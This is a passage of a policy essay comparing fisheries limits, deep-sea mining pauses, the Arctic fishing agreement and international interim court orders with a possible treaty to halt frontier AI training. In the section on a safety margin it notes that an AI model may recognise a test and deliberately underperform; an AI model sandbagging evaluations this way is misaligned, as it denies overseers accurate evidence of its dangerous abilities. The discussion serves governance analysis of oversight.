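The advice still had some effect. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) forecasts a 2026 catch about half that of the year before. The stock has recovered to about 3.2 million tonnes, just above Blim, helped by a reasonable number of young fish. ICES advises a catch of no more than 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Jonassen's *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (2026) calls this more than double the previous advice, while Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) calls it an 11% cut in catches. Both are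 right, because governments had gone far beyond the previous advice. Even if governments follow the new advice, the Norwegian institute puts the risk of the stock falling below Blim in 2028 at 33%.

Mackerel had reference points, but the six claimants have no common long-term plan for responding to them and have never agreed how to divide a smaller catch. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 159,263 in 2011, and countries that had fished it for longer were unwilling to give up an equivalent share. Norway and Russia, by contrast, have split the cod roughly equally since the 1970s. A limit on AI training would raise the same problem of division. Allotting computation according to past use would favour the United States and China, and countries that started later would object.

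Governments also try to soften a rule when it is about to hurt them. In June 2026 the UK, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands asked for tests of a rule with a minimum level of fishing, so that the permitted catch would not fall to zero. They cited the need to balance recovery with "socio-economic considerations" (ICES, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, 2026). That is understandable, since fishing communities need an income. Developers would make a similar request whenever a model came close to a threshold for halting training.

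Governments have treated outsiders more firmly. The EU, the UK and Iceland decided in June to bar Russian vessels from their ports if they carried more mackerel than an agreed limit allowed, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). A group of governments could similarly close its markets to models from developers that ignored a training limit, subject to the trade rules discussed earlier.

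### A safety margin for AI tests

Suppose independent testers score models from 0 to 100 on how much the models help novices plan a biological weapon, and governments agree on a limit of 50. A higher score means more danger, so the trigger has to be below the limit. The same formula with a minus sign, 50 × exp(−1.645σ), gives a trigger of about 36 if σ is 0.2 and about 26 if σ is 0.4.

In the argument over the half-trained model, some experts' criticism of the test is currently a reason to wait. The formula would change that, because a less precise test has a larger σ and therefore a lower trigger. A score of 30 would require action only if the critics were right that the test is imprecise. Developers would also gain from paying for better tests, as fishers gain from better surveys.

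The response could be gradual as well. If the trigger were a score of 36 and the limit 50, a developer whose model scored below 36 might be free to quadruple its training computation before the next outside test. At 43, halfway between the two, the developer could add only half as much computation before testing again, and at 50 it would have to stop. Target points are harder to copy, because there is no ideal level of weapons skill for a model. They could apply to protection instead, such as a standard of data-centre security that developers should normally exceed.

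The margin would also have to allow for progress between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. The company aimed to design the tests to give warning while the dangerous level was still at least a sixfold increase away.

### The thresholds developers have set

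Other developers' policies have similar features. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and lower "alert thresholds". Crossing an alert threshold is meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. The critical levels cover dangers including misuse for weapons and cyberattacks.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, and promises to halt further development until it has specified them. Another "Critical" threshold is AI research so fast that a generation of progress takes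 a fifth as long as it did in 2024. The Critical thresholds are the closest equivalents to a limit reference point that triggers a training halt, but OpenAI both wrote them and decides when a model has reached them. People can also disagree about whether help is "meaningful", whereas anyone can compare ICES's estimate of a stock with its published limit.

Developers have also allowed for competition. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because competitors would carry on. The mackerel states face a similar problem, since a country that cuts its catch alone leaves more fish for the others. Developers would be more likely to keep to their thresholds if the main competitors had agreed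 to stop at the same point.

### Computation as a provisional trigger

Training compute is easier to use as a trigger than a model's ability, because developers know it roughly in advance and inspectors could check it against chip and electricity records. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold leads to duties such as reporting and safety planning but does not stop the training run.

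These thresholds resemble the provisional reference points in Annex II, since legislators chose them partly by analogy with earlier models. They also need regular revision, as Annex II requires for its reference points. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original value within two years to catch equally capable models. Regulators can therefore reasonably use computation to decide which training runs need outside tests, but the amount of computation alone is a poor reason to halt a run.

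### Where the comparison fails

ICES can calculate σ for mackerel because it has decades of catch records, egg surveys and tagging data, and because fish grow and die at fairly regular rates. Even so, more than 40% of the stock it forecast for 2027 consisted of young fish whose numbers it had to assume. AI tests stop being useful too quickly to produce a comparable record, so governments would have to agree on a value for σ with little data. A sudden jump in ability is a bigger problem. If a model went from 30 to 60 between two tests, it would pass the limit before anyone could slow training. More frequent tests or a lower trigger would reduce this danger but also delay more training runs that turned out to be harmless.

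The formula allows only for random error. Unlike fish in a survey, an AI model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, and a developer that wants to keep training has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. Fisheries scientists have a milder version of this problem. ICES gives very little weight to mackerel catch figures from before 2000 because it suspects that fishers substantially underreported them. If AI test scores are always too low, a wider margin would be a cruder remedy than independent testers with full access to the model.

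A halt on AI training would also be harder to end than a fishing closure. When fishing stops, the stock can grow back above its trigger, so regulators can use the same measurement to close and reopen a fishery. A saved model does not become less capable during a halt, and better testing methods may raise its score. If training could resume only once the score fell, the halt might never end. Governments would need to agree on a separate condition for resuming, such as data-centre security that has passed outside inspection, or safeguards that independent testers have tried and failed to break.

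## Pauses before an activity begins: deep-sea mining and Arctic fishing

Scientists can set a catch limit for mackerel because people have caught and counted them for decades. An activity that has not started has no such record, and governments have sometimes responded by agreeing not to let it start. A precautionary pause, or moratorium, is a decision not to authorise an activity until stated gaps in knowledge or regulation are filled. A halt on AI training runs larger than any so far would be one. The countries that oversee deep-sea mining have argued for years about a moratorium without adopting it, but nine countries and the EU agreed not to fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean after only about two years of formal talks.

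### Who controls the deep seabed

Polymetallic nodules are lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie on large parts of the deep ocean floor, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind. No country can claim it, and a company can mine it only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Every party to the convention is automatically a member of the Authority, which has more than 170 members, according to IISD's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

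All members sit in the Assembly, which sets general policy. A Council of 36 members decides on individual projects, with advice from a Legal and Technical Commission of 41 elected experts. So far the Authority has issued 31 contracts to 21 contractors, all for exploration, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Exploration contracts let a contractor survey the seabed and test equipment but not mine commercially.

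Commercial mining needs further rules, which are the unfinished part of the Authority's "mining code". Members have worked on them for about a decade. In July 2026 the Council still disagreed about how to price environmental damage, what rights coastal states should have and how to prevent monopolies. One observer asked how anyone could quantify what is not yet known.

### Nauru's two-year deadline

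Governments foresaw that some members might stall the mining rules. A 1994 agreement, which revised the seabed regime to satisfy industrialised countries, lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract demand that the Council finish those rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and a company has applied, the Council must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application.

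In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which now calls itself Naoero, demanded that the Council of the International Seabed Authority finish its mining code within two years. Nauru acted on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a company it sponsors. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. The Council declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without one and aimed to finish it in 2025, but missed that date too.

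No company has yet applied to the Authority for a mining contract, so nobody has tested what the rule requires. Some members think the Council would have to approve an application, while others think it could consider one and refuse. A legal opinion published by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) describes this as a "stark divergence of view". It also cites an earlier opinion's conclusion that members are legally required, not just allowed, to defer mining.

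An AI treaty that paused large training runs until its members agreed on safety rules would raise the same problem. If the pause ended automatically after two years, governments that wanted the runs would have little reason to agree on strict rules. If it lasted until everyone agreed, governments that opposed the runs would have little reason to agree on any rules.

### The arguments over a mining pause

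By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining, according to IISD. They argue mainly that mining could do permanent damage to places that scientists barely know. Nodules take millions of years to form, and many animals live on them. Rabone and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about nine in ten animal species in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone had no scientific description. Some delegates also doubt that the Authority would earn enough from mining to share much with poorer countries, especially if it had to compensate those that mine the same metals on land.

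Supporters of mining reply that industry needs the metals and that mining on land also destroys habitats and harms people. Nauru and Tonga, which sponsor contractors, hope for income. Contractors point out that they have spent money on exploration, expecting rules to follow. One observer group told the Assembly in July that science is never certain. Pakistan replied that this does not make science unimportant. That is fair, but a pause that lasted until all doubt was gone would never end.

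Vanuatu asked the Assembly to identify the most important gaps in knowledge and a way to judge when the evidence is adequate. In the discussions, delegates distinguished the "best available science" from "sufficient scientific evidence", much as WTO judges did with Article 5.7. A pause needs a test for when to end it, and Vanuatu's proposal would provide one, but members did not reach consensus on it.

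The delay may also be slowing the research. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission reported in July that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than planned and had blamed the lack of rules for commercial mining. Contractors pay for many deep-sea biological surveys, so a pause meant to give scientists time could leave them with less data. A training halt could have the same effect if AI developers cut their safety testing along with their training. Governments that wanted research to continue during either pause would probably have to pay for it themselves.

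### Why 46 countries are not enough

The 46 countries are about a quarter of the Authority's members. The Assembly tries to decide by consensus, and if that fails it needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Only 85 member states attended in July 2026, and two-thirds of those would be 57, still more than 46. The Assembly also has to work with the Council on general policy, and members have disagreed for several sessions about whether to adopt a general policy on protecting the marine environment.

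The Council's voting rules favour applicants. If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a project, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of four groups of members. One group is the four countries that have invested most in seabed mining, so two of them could save a project by voting for it. If the Council does not act within a set period, normally 60 days, the project goes ahead. The 46 might therefore be unable to stop a project once the Commission had recommended it.

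But the Council has to adopt the mining code by consensus, so a single member can hold it up. A country that wants a moratorium can get much the same result without winning a vote, by insisting on stricter rules or further study. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council again finished its session in July without a code.

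The delay in seabed mining resembles the EC's undeclared freeze on modified crops, but nobody has successfully challenged it in court. The Authority is still writing its rules, whereas the EC had an approval procedure and stopped using it. The delay has kept commercial miners off the international seabed, as the 46 states wanted. However, members have not agreed on an end date, a research plan or a test for lifting it, which gives companies a good reason to look for another route to mining.

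### The American route

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that owns NORI, sought permission through the United States instead, which has not joined the convention. In March 2025 its subsidiary The Metals Company USA announced that it would apply to mine under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. The following month President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the Act for mining in international waters. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States holds that countries outside the convention may mine the seabed as one of the freedoms of the high seas.

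In August 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published The Metals Company's application for an exploration licence and a commercial permit, according to the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). On 30 September conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company. They complained that the agency had not let the public see studies of the environmental effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

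The Metals Company expected a final decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The United States awarded exploration leases in November, as Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. Those leases cover American federal waters, where the International Seabed Authority has no jurisdiction.

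A formal pause would not have prevented any of this. Even if all the Authority's members voted for a moratorium, the United States could issue permits anyway. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent harm, exercise due diligence and assess the environmental impact before it lets anyone mine. Mathlouthi separates the convention's rules on pollution from its bargain over who may take the minerals, and also relies on the fact that sediment stirred up by mining will drift out of the licensed area. By the same argument, a country that stayed out of a training halt would owe its neighbours care but would not have to stop training.

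Members of the Authority have more power over their own companies than over the United States. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its system, and makes them responsible for ensuring that their nationals follow its rules. A legal opinion published by Greenpeace (2026) examines what these articles require of the Netherlands. The Metals Company needs a ship as well as a permit to mine, and its main engineering partner, Allseas, has large operations in the country.

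Frontier AI depends even more on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined a training halt, they could make it much harder for a country outside the halt to expand its data centres, though that country could still use the chips it already had.

The Authority's members have not yet agreed on a common response. In July the Assembly discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS for an advisory opinion on mining outside the system. Antsygina points out in *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that the proposal names no state but clearly concerns the American route. Members could not agree on whether to request an opinion or what to ask, and will keep working on draft questions before the next session. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a campaign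 group, warned them not to use such a request as an excuse to delay action against their own companies.

### The NORI and TOML orders

The Authority tried to find out whether its contractors were helping the American project. In January 2026 it asked all 21 to report anything that might put them in breach of their obligations, and all replied that they had nothing to report. The Legal and Technical Commission then singled out NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), both subsidiaries of The Metals Company. In March the Authority asked NORI whether it had helped anyone to appropriate seabed minerals outside the convention, and whether it had shared its exploration data for that purpose. The questions were pointed because, as Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, the areas in the US application overlap heavily with those that NORI and TOML explore under contract.

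NORI did not answer the questions but asked for their legal basis, the criteria and the evidence. On 5 June it took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and TOML did the same. They were the first contractors to sue the Authority there. They asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and stop the Authority from using any findings from it until judgment. NORI was also worried about its exploration contract, which would expire on 22 July unless the Council extended it.

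The Authority replied that it had only asked questions, had decided nothing, and would respect the companies' rights. It added that the convention bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion.

The Chamber issued its orders on 18 July. In the NORI order, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the judges accepted that they could not decide for the Authority which contractors to investigate or what to conclude. But they held that due process is "extraneous" to that discretion, so they could review whether the Authority was acting fairly. The Council itself had demanded due process "at every stage" of the inquiry. The judges also reasoned that a company cannot ordinarily regain a lost chance to take part in a decision, and that money may not make up for the loss.

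The judges unanimously told the Authority to follow due process and to give NORI the information and a reasonable time to answer the questions properly. They told both sides to co-operate but did not suspend the inquiry. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, thinks a suspension would have curtailed the Authority's supervision before anyone had established a breach.

Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract for five years. Several members stressed that the extension did not clear the company. The Council also gave the Commission until the end of its session in mid-2027 to supply the information that NORI and TOML wanted, so the inquiry will probably move slowly. The Chamber has not yet decided whether the Authority acted unlawfully.

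It may also have to decide whether a parent company can keep one subsidiary inside the system while another mines outside it. In a declaration attached to the order, Judge Kittichaisaree raised this arrangement as a possible evasion of treaty obligations or misuse of the rule that each company is a separate legal person. A training halt would face the same problem almost at once, because a developer in a member country could set up a sister company abroad, send it the half-trained weights and finish the run there. A halt treaty should therefore cover transfers of weights and training methods, and treat training by a developer's affiliates as the developer's own.

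### What AI developers could demand

Suppose an international body is investigating the half-trained model from the earlier example and may order a halt. On the Chamber's reasoning, the developer could ask which rule it may have broken, what the tests found, how the body will judge its answers and what penalties could follow. It could also demand reasons for any preliminary finding and enough time to correct the problem. The Chamber drew most of these elements from the Authority's documents. One of those documents also warns of a conflict of interest when the same body grants contracts and enforces them. An AI agency that both licensed and halted training runs would often face the same objection.

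The developer could make these demands before the body ordered anything, since NORI succeeded at the stage of written questions, but could probably not stop the investigation. If the body had already imposed a halt without a hearing, a court might well order a prompt hearing and leave the halt in place until then, though the NORI order does not settle that.

These rights would be hard to reconcile with an urgent halt. The half-trained model needs only about another month of training, and a developer with advance notice could finish the run or copy the weights elsewhere. A treaty could therefore allow a stop of a week or two without notice, followed by a hearing. Full disclosure of a weapons test could also reveal dangerous information or help the developer train the model to pass, so the body could show sensitive results only to cleared experts acting for the developer. There is a similar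 balance between openness and confidentiality in the Authority's documents.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could delay a training run. On 29 June, before the hearing, the Chamber's president asked both sides not to do anything that might frustrate a later order. The Authority responded by advising its Commission to suspend work on NORI's extension and on the companies' queries about the inquiry. The Commission resumed work on the extension about a week later, mainly because the contract was about to expire. A week would be a substantial delay for a training run with a month left.

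All this assumes the developer has a court to go to. NORI could sue because the convention gives contractors access to the Chamber, and its rights came partly from its contract and the Council's instructions. Under an AI treaty without such a clause, a developer would have to rely on national courts or ask its government to complain. A body that could stop a company's main business without outside review would have trouble attracting members, and fair procedures would make its findings more credible. These are reasons to include the clause, though states designing a halt might be tempted to leave it out.

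### The Central Arctic Ocean

The high seas around the North Pole cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, somewhat more than the Mediterranean. Ice used to keep fishing boats out, but by the 2000s part of the area was open water in summer. Nobody knew whether the area held enough fish to be worth catching. The United States and Russia had reason to be careful, because in the 1980s foreign fleets fished heavily for pollock in an unregulated part of the Bering Sea between them, and the stock collapsed within a few years.

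The United States closed its own Arctic waters to commercial fishing in 2009. In 2015 the five countries whose waters surround the central Arctic (Canada, Denmark for Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States) declared that their boats would stay out of the high seas there until suitable rules existed. They then brought in China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU, whose fleets were the most likely to fish there. All ten signed a binding agreement in October 2018, which took effect in June 2021.

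Each party promises to let its vessels fish commercially in the area only under conservation rules that a regional fisheries body or the parties themselves have adopted. So far this has kept commercial fishing out. The parties must run a joint research programme to find out what lives there and whether a fishery could be sustainable. They can allow small exploratory catches only within agreed limits.

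The Arctic fishing ban lasts for an initial 16 years, until 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. Russia has remained a party through the war in Ukraine.

The agreement is the closest precedent in international law for halting AI training in advance. The United States, China and Russia accepted a binding limit on an activity before it began, without evidence of harm. But they gave up very little. No boats were fishing in the area, no investors were waiting for a return, and surveys since then have found few fish of commercial interest.

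### Whaling and geoengineering

Whaling was already an old industry when the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Members could exempt themselves by objecting, and Norway still hunts whales under its objection. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure but kept killing whales under scientific research permits. In 2014 the ICJ held that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

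The Commission had planned to review the zero limits by 1990. Its scientists later devised a cautious method for setting catch limits, but members never agreed to use it. The moratorium saved many whales, but it also gave whaling countries reason to think a temporary pause might become permanent whatever the science showed. AI developers would probably have the same suspicion. Japan's permits illustrate a risk of the exemption for supervised research discussed earlier, because a government that issues research permits to its own industry has little reason to be strict.

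The geoengineering decision of 2010 resembles the Arctic agreement more, since hardly anyone was trying to cool the planet at the time. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity took place without an adequate scientific basis and a proper assessment of the risks. They made an exception for small, controlled studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. Since 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, has released balloons containing sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are tiny, but the non-binding pause did not stop even a very small company in a country outside the convention.

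### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

The Arctic agreement was easier to reach because no industry existed yet, few countries had to agree and the ban had an end date. Frontier AI fails the first condition. Developers already earn money from their models, and governments want them for their economies and armed forces. States could try to recreate the condition by pausing only training runs much larger than any so far, so that nobody would have to give up an existing product. But companies have already ordered chips and built data centres for those larger runs. Deep-sea mining companies have not started commercial production either, but their hopes of profit have been enough to prevent a formal pause.

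AI comes closer to meeting the second condition. The United States and China host most frontier training, and only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs. A halt would therefore need fewer initial signatures than the Arctic agreement did, but the governments signing it would have far more to lose. The Arctic countries also had a geographical advantage because their own waters surround the area. The nearest equivalent for AI is control over advanced chips, which becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the computation developers need. If a major AI power stayed out, the halt, like the Authority's rules, would not bind the country most likely to break it.

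An end date is the easiest feature to copy, but 16 years would be far too long for an AI pause because a fixed limit on computation goes out of date much sooner. An AI pause would more plausibly last six months or a year and then lapse unless the members renewed it. That would reassure countries that feared it would become indefinite, as the whaling moratorium did. But if renewal required consensus, any one member could end the pause, so governments that expected the danger to grow would want renewal by a large majority instead.

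The joint research programme may be harder to reproduce in a training halt than the end date, because a halt can block some of the research it is meant to allow. The Arctic approach would work best for an activity that governments can first study in a limited form and that no company yet depends on. One candidate is letting AI systems design and train their successors without human supervision, which researchers could study with small models in isolated data centres. Governments would have to act early, because developers already use AI in their own research and will find full automation harder to give up once they rely on it.

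## Interim orders by international courts under scientific uncertainty

Negotiating even a short pause takes months, but the half-trained model in the earlier example needs only about one more month of training. A foreign government wanting to stop the run could instead sue the host country and ask for an interim order, a binding order to preserve rights or prevent harm until judgment. International courts call these orders "provisional measures". They seem well suited to precaution, because judges must decide on them before hearing all the evidence. Tullio Treves, then a judge at ITLOS, wrote in 1999 that a precautionary approach seemed to him "inherent in the very notion" of such orders.

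### What a government must show

The ICJ and ITLOS apply much the same test, which ITLOS's seabed chamber restated in the NORI order of July 2026. The applicant must first point to a treaty or some other form of consent that seems to give the court jurisdiction over the dispute, though the court need not be sure that it does. The rights the applicant wants to protect must be plausible, and the order must be linked to them. There must also be a real and imminent risk that, before the final judgment, those rights will suffer irreparable prejudice, meaning harm that neither money nor a later ruling could make up for.

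It is less clear how much evidence of wrongdoing the applicant needs at this stage. The seabed chamber asked only whether NORI's claimed right was plausible, although NORI's opponent also wanted "some colourable evidence" of a violation. The ICJ has sometimes been stricter. In 2017 it refused part of Ukraine's request against Russia because Ukraine had not produced enough evidence that the people it accused of financing terrorism had acted with the necessary intent. A government complaining about AI would prefer the chamber's approach, because its right to protection from serious harm is easier to establish than the danger of a particular model.

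The ICJ's statute mentions only the parties' rights, but Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also allows an order to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment". An applicant relying on this ground need not show that its own rights are at risk. Under the convention, many disputes go to arbitrators chosen for the case, and ITLOS can issue an urgent order while the parties are still appointing them. The arbitrators can later change or cancel it.

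### French nuclear tests

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific in 1966. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop the tests until it decided whether they were lawful. Australia said fallout was landing on its territory. France refused to appear in court, but had told Australia the amounts were too small to endanger anyone's health. The Court held that the available information, including reports by the UN's committee on radiation, did not rule out the possibility that Australia could show irreparable damage. By eight votes to six, it told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory, and it made a similar order for New Zealand.

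That threshold is very close to the "could not rule out" standard that AI developers have used to justify extra safeguards. But the French tests were known to release radioactive material, and the dispute was about its effects. With a training run, it is also uncertain whether anything harmful would reach another country.

France ignored the orders and tested again in 1973 and 1974. It also withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. French leaders then announced that future tests would be underground. In December 1974 the Court held that these public statements legally bound France, and it closed the cases without ruling on whether atmospheric tests were lawful.

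In 1995 France announced more underground nuclear tests. New Zealand tried to reopen its case and asked for another interim order, arguing that precaution required France to prove the tests safe beforehand. The Court refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. It therefore did not rule on the precaution argument, and France carried out six tests before stopping in January 1996. A ruling on AI that covered only initial training could become irrelevant in the same way.

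### Southern bluefin tuna

Japan, Australia and New Zealand managed southern bluefin tuna together under a 1993 treaty. In 1998 and 1999 Japan caught more than its agreed quota in what it called an experimental programme. According to ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), all three countries accepted that the stock was at its lowest level in history. Japan argued that the extra fishing posed no further threat and would help scientists judge whether the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand argued that it could endanger the stock's existence, and asked the tribunal to stop the programme and hold Japan to its quota.

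The judges said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but that the countries should act with "prudence and caution". They ordered the countries to keep to the last agreed annual quotas of 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. The countries had to take the 1999 experimental catch into account when calculating their totals for 1999 and 2000. Eighteen of the 22 judges voted for these limits. Before the order, Japan had promised to end the 1999 programme on a date that fell four days after it, but had promised nothing about the two further years it had planned.

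Judge Treves thought it was urgent to stop the tuna stock's trend towards collapse, although he did not think the stock was likely to collapse in the few months before arbitrators could take over. A government worried about AI progress in general might use the same reasoning, but the parties in that case agreed that the tuna stock was declining, and there is no similar agreement on whether AI risk is rising or falling.

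Japan's case for experimental fishing resembles a developer's argument that only further training can show what a model will do. The tribunal allowed a country to continue experimental fishing if the other two agreed or if it counted the fish against its own quota. Governments could similarly let a developer train a model for research if the training counted against an agreed allowance of computation.

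In August 2000 the arbitrators decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because the 1993 treaty left such disputes to procedures that all sides had accepted. They revoked the limits, which had applied for almost a year. Interim orders can thus restrict an activity for a long time in a case that no court has the power to decide. The limits may also have achieved less than they seemed to, because reviews of the tuna trade in 2006 found evidence that Japanese catches had far exceeded the reported figures for about two decades.

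### The MOX plant at Sellafield

In October 2001 the United Kingdom authorised a plant on the Irish Sea to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium. In *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to suspend the authorisation before the plant's planned start around 20 December. Ireland argued that starting the plant was close to irreversible, because stopping the plutonium feed would not by itself restore the earlier position. It also argued that precaution required the United Kingdom to prove that no harm would follow. The United Kingdom called any risk of pollution "infinitesimally small" and said that Ireland had proved neither serious harm nor irreparable damage to its rights.

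In the *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS refused to stop the plant because it saw no urgency in the short period before arbitrators took over, which it expected to happen in early February 2002. It did not decide who had the burden of proof. It also recorded British promises that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material by sea and would export no fuel before October 2002. But it held that the duty to co-operate creates rights that an interim order can protect, and it unanimously ordered Ireland and Britain to exchange information, monitor the plant's effects and devise measures to prevent pollution.

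Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum warned in a separate opinion that relying on precaution at this stage could make interim orders almost automatic. An applicant would need only a plausible account of a risk, and the other side would lose its rights for months without a full hearing. That is a good reason to keep the urgency requirement. But the tribunal's reasoning about the short period would fit AI badly, because a training run could finish in the roughly seven weeks between the plant's start and the arbitrators' appointment.

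The arbitrators suspended the case in June 2003 because the EU's highest court might have exclusive jurisdiction (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The MOX Plant Case*, 2003). Ireland asked them to forbid all liquid discharges from the plant and to cap other discharges from the site at 2002 levels. They refused but kept the order to co-operate. In 2006 the EU court held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute elsewhere. Ireland later withdrew, and no international court ever decided whether the plant endangered the Irish Sea. The plant produced far less fuel than planned, and its owner announced its closure in 2011.

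### Land reclamation in the Straits of Johor

In September 2003, Malaysia asked ITLOS to suspend some of Singapore's work to extend its coast into the narrow straits between the two countries. The tribunal found that the work might harm the marine environment and that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to assess the effects together (ITLOS, 2003). It ordered them to appoint independent experts, who would have up to a year to study the project and propose remedies, but it did not suspend the work. It also ordered Singapore, taking the experts' reports into account, not to build in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the environment.

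This order worked better than any of the others. The experts identified harmful effects, and the two governments settled in April 2005. Singapore agreed to change part of the design and to compensate Malaysian fishermen. Joint experts could examine saved copies of a half-trained model in much the same way, but would have weeks instead of a year. A theft of the model's weights would also be irreversible, whereas Singapore could still alter its unfinished shoreline.

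### Pulp mills and oil wells

In May 2006 Argentina asked the ICJ to suspend construction of the two Uruguayan pulp mills that later led to the 2010 judgment. Argentina said the mills would pollute the shared river and damage tourism. The Court refused by fourteen votes to one. It reasoned that building the mills was not itself causing irreparable harm, and that neither mill would begin operating for at least a year. It added that if Uruguay kept building, it took the risk that the Court might later order the mills removed. One of the two companies moved its project elsewhere. The other company's mill opened in November 2007, and in 2010 the Court let it stay.

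A host government would compare training a model to building a mill, and releasing the model to operating the mill. On that view, other countries could return to court shortly before release. The comparison fails if someone steals the weights or the model causes damage during testing, as happened in the incidents of 2026.

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire both claimed an area of seabed where Ghana had licensed oil companies. In February 2015 Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of ITLOS to suspend all of Ghana's oil exploration and production there. The judges found too little evidence of an imminent risk of serious environmental harm. But drilling permanently alters the seabed, and they thought no payment could fully restore Côte d'Ivoire's position if the area turned out to belong to it.

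In April 2015 the chamber barred new drilling but let Ghana continue work on wells where drilling had already taken place. A complete stop would have been very expensive, and idle equipment might have deteriorated and polluted the sea. The chamber also required Ghana to monitor all the work strictly and to prevent anyone from using information from its exploration to Côte d'Ivoire's disadvantage. In September 2017 it drew a boundary close to the one Ghana had proposed and found that Ghana had not violated Côte d'Ivoire's rights. Ghana had therefore forgone new wells for more than two years in an area that was mostly its own.

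By the same logic, a court might let the current training run finish but forbid a larger one. However, the chamber's worry about idle equipment hardly applies to AI, because a paused training run poses no physical danger.

### How readily courts stop an activity

| Case | Days from request to order | Did the court order a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Tests (1973) | 44 | Yes |
| Southern Bluefin Tuna (1999) | 28 | Only for fishing above the quotas |
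| MOX Plant (2001) | 24 | No |
| Land Reclamation (2003) | 33 | No |
| Pulp Mills (2006) | 70 | No |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire (2015) | 57 | Only for new drilling |

Judges who cannot settle the science are more willing to order governments to share information or study a problem together than to stop the activity. This makes sense because a joint study imposes little burden if the fears prove wrong, and it produces better evidence for the final ruling. But a study does not protect anyone from harm that occurs before it is finished.

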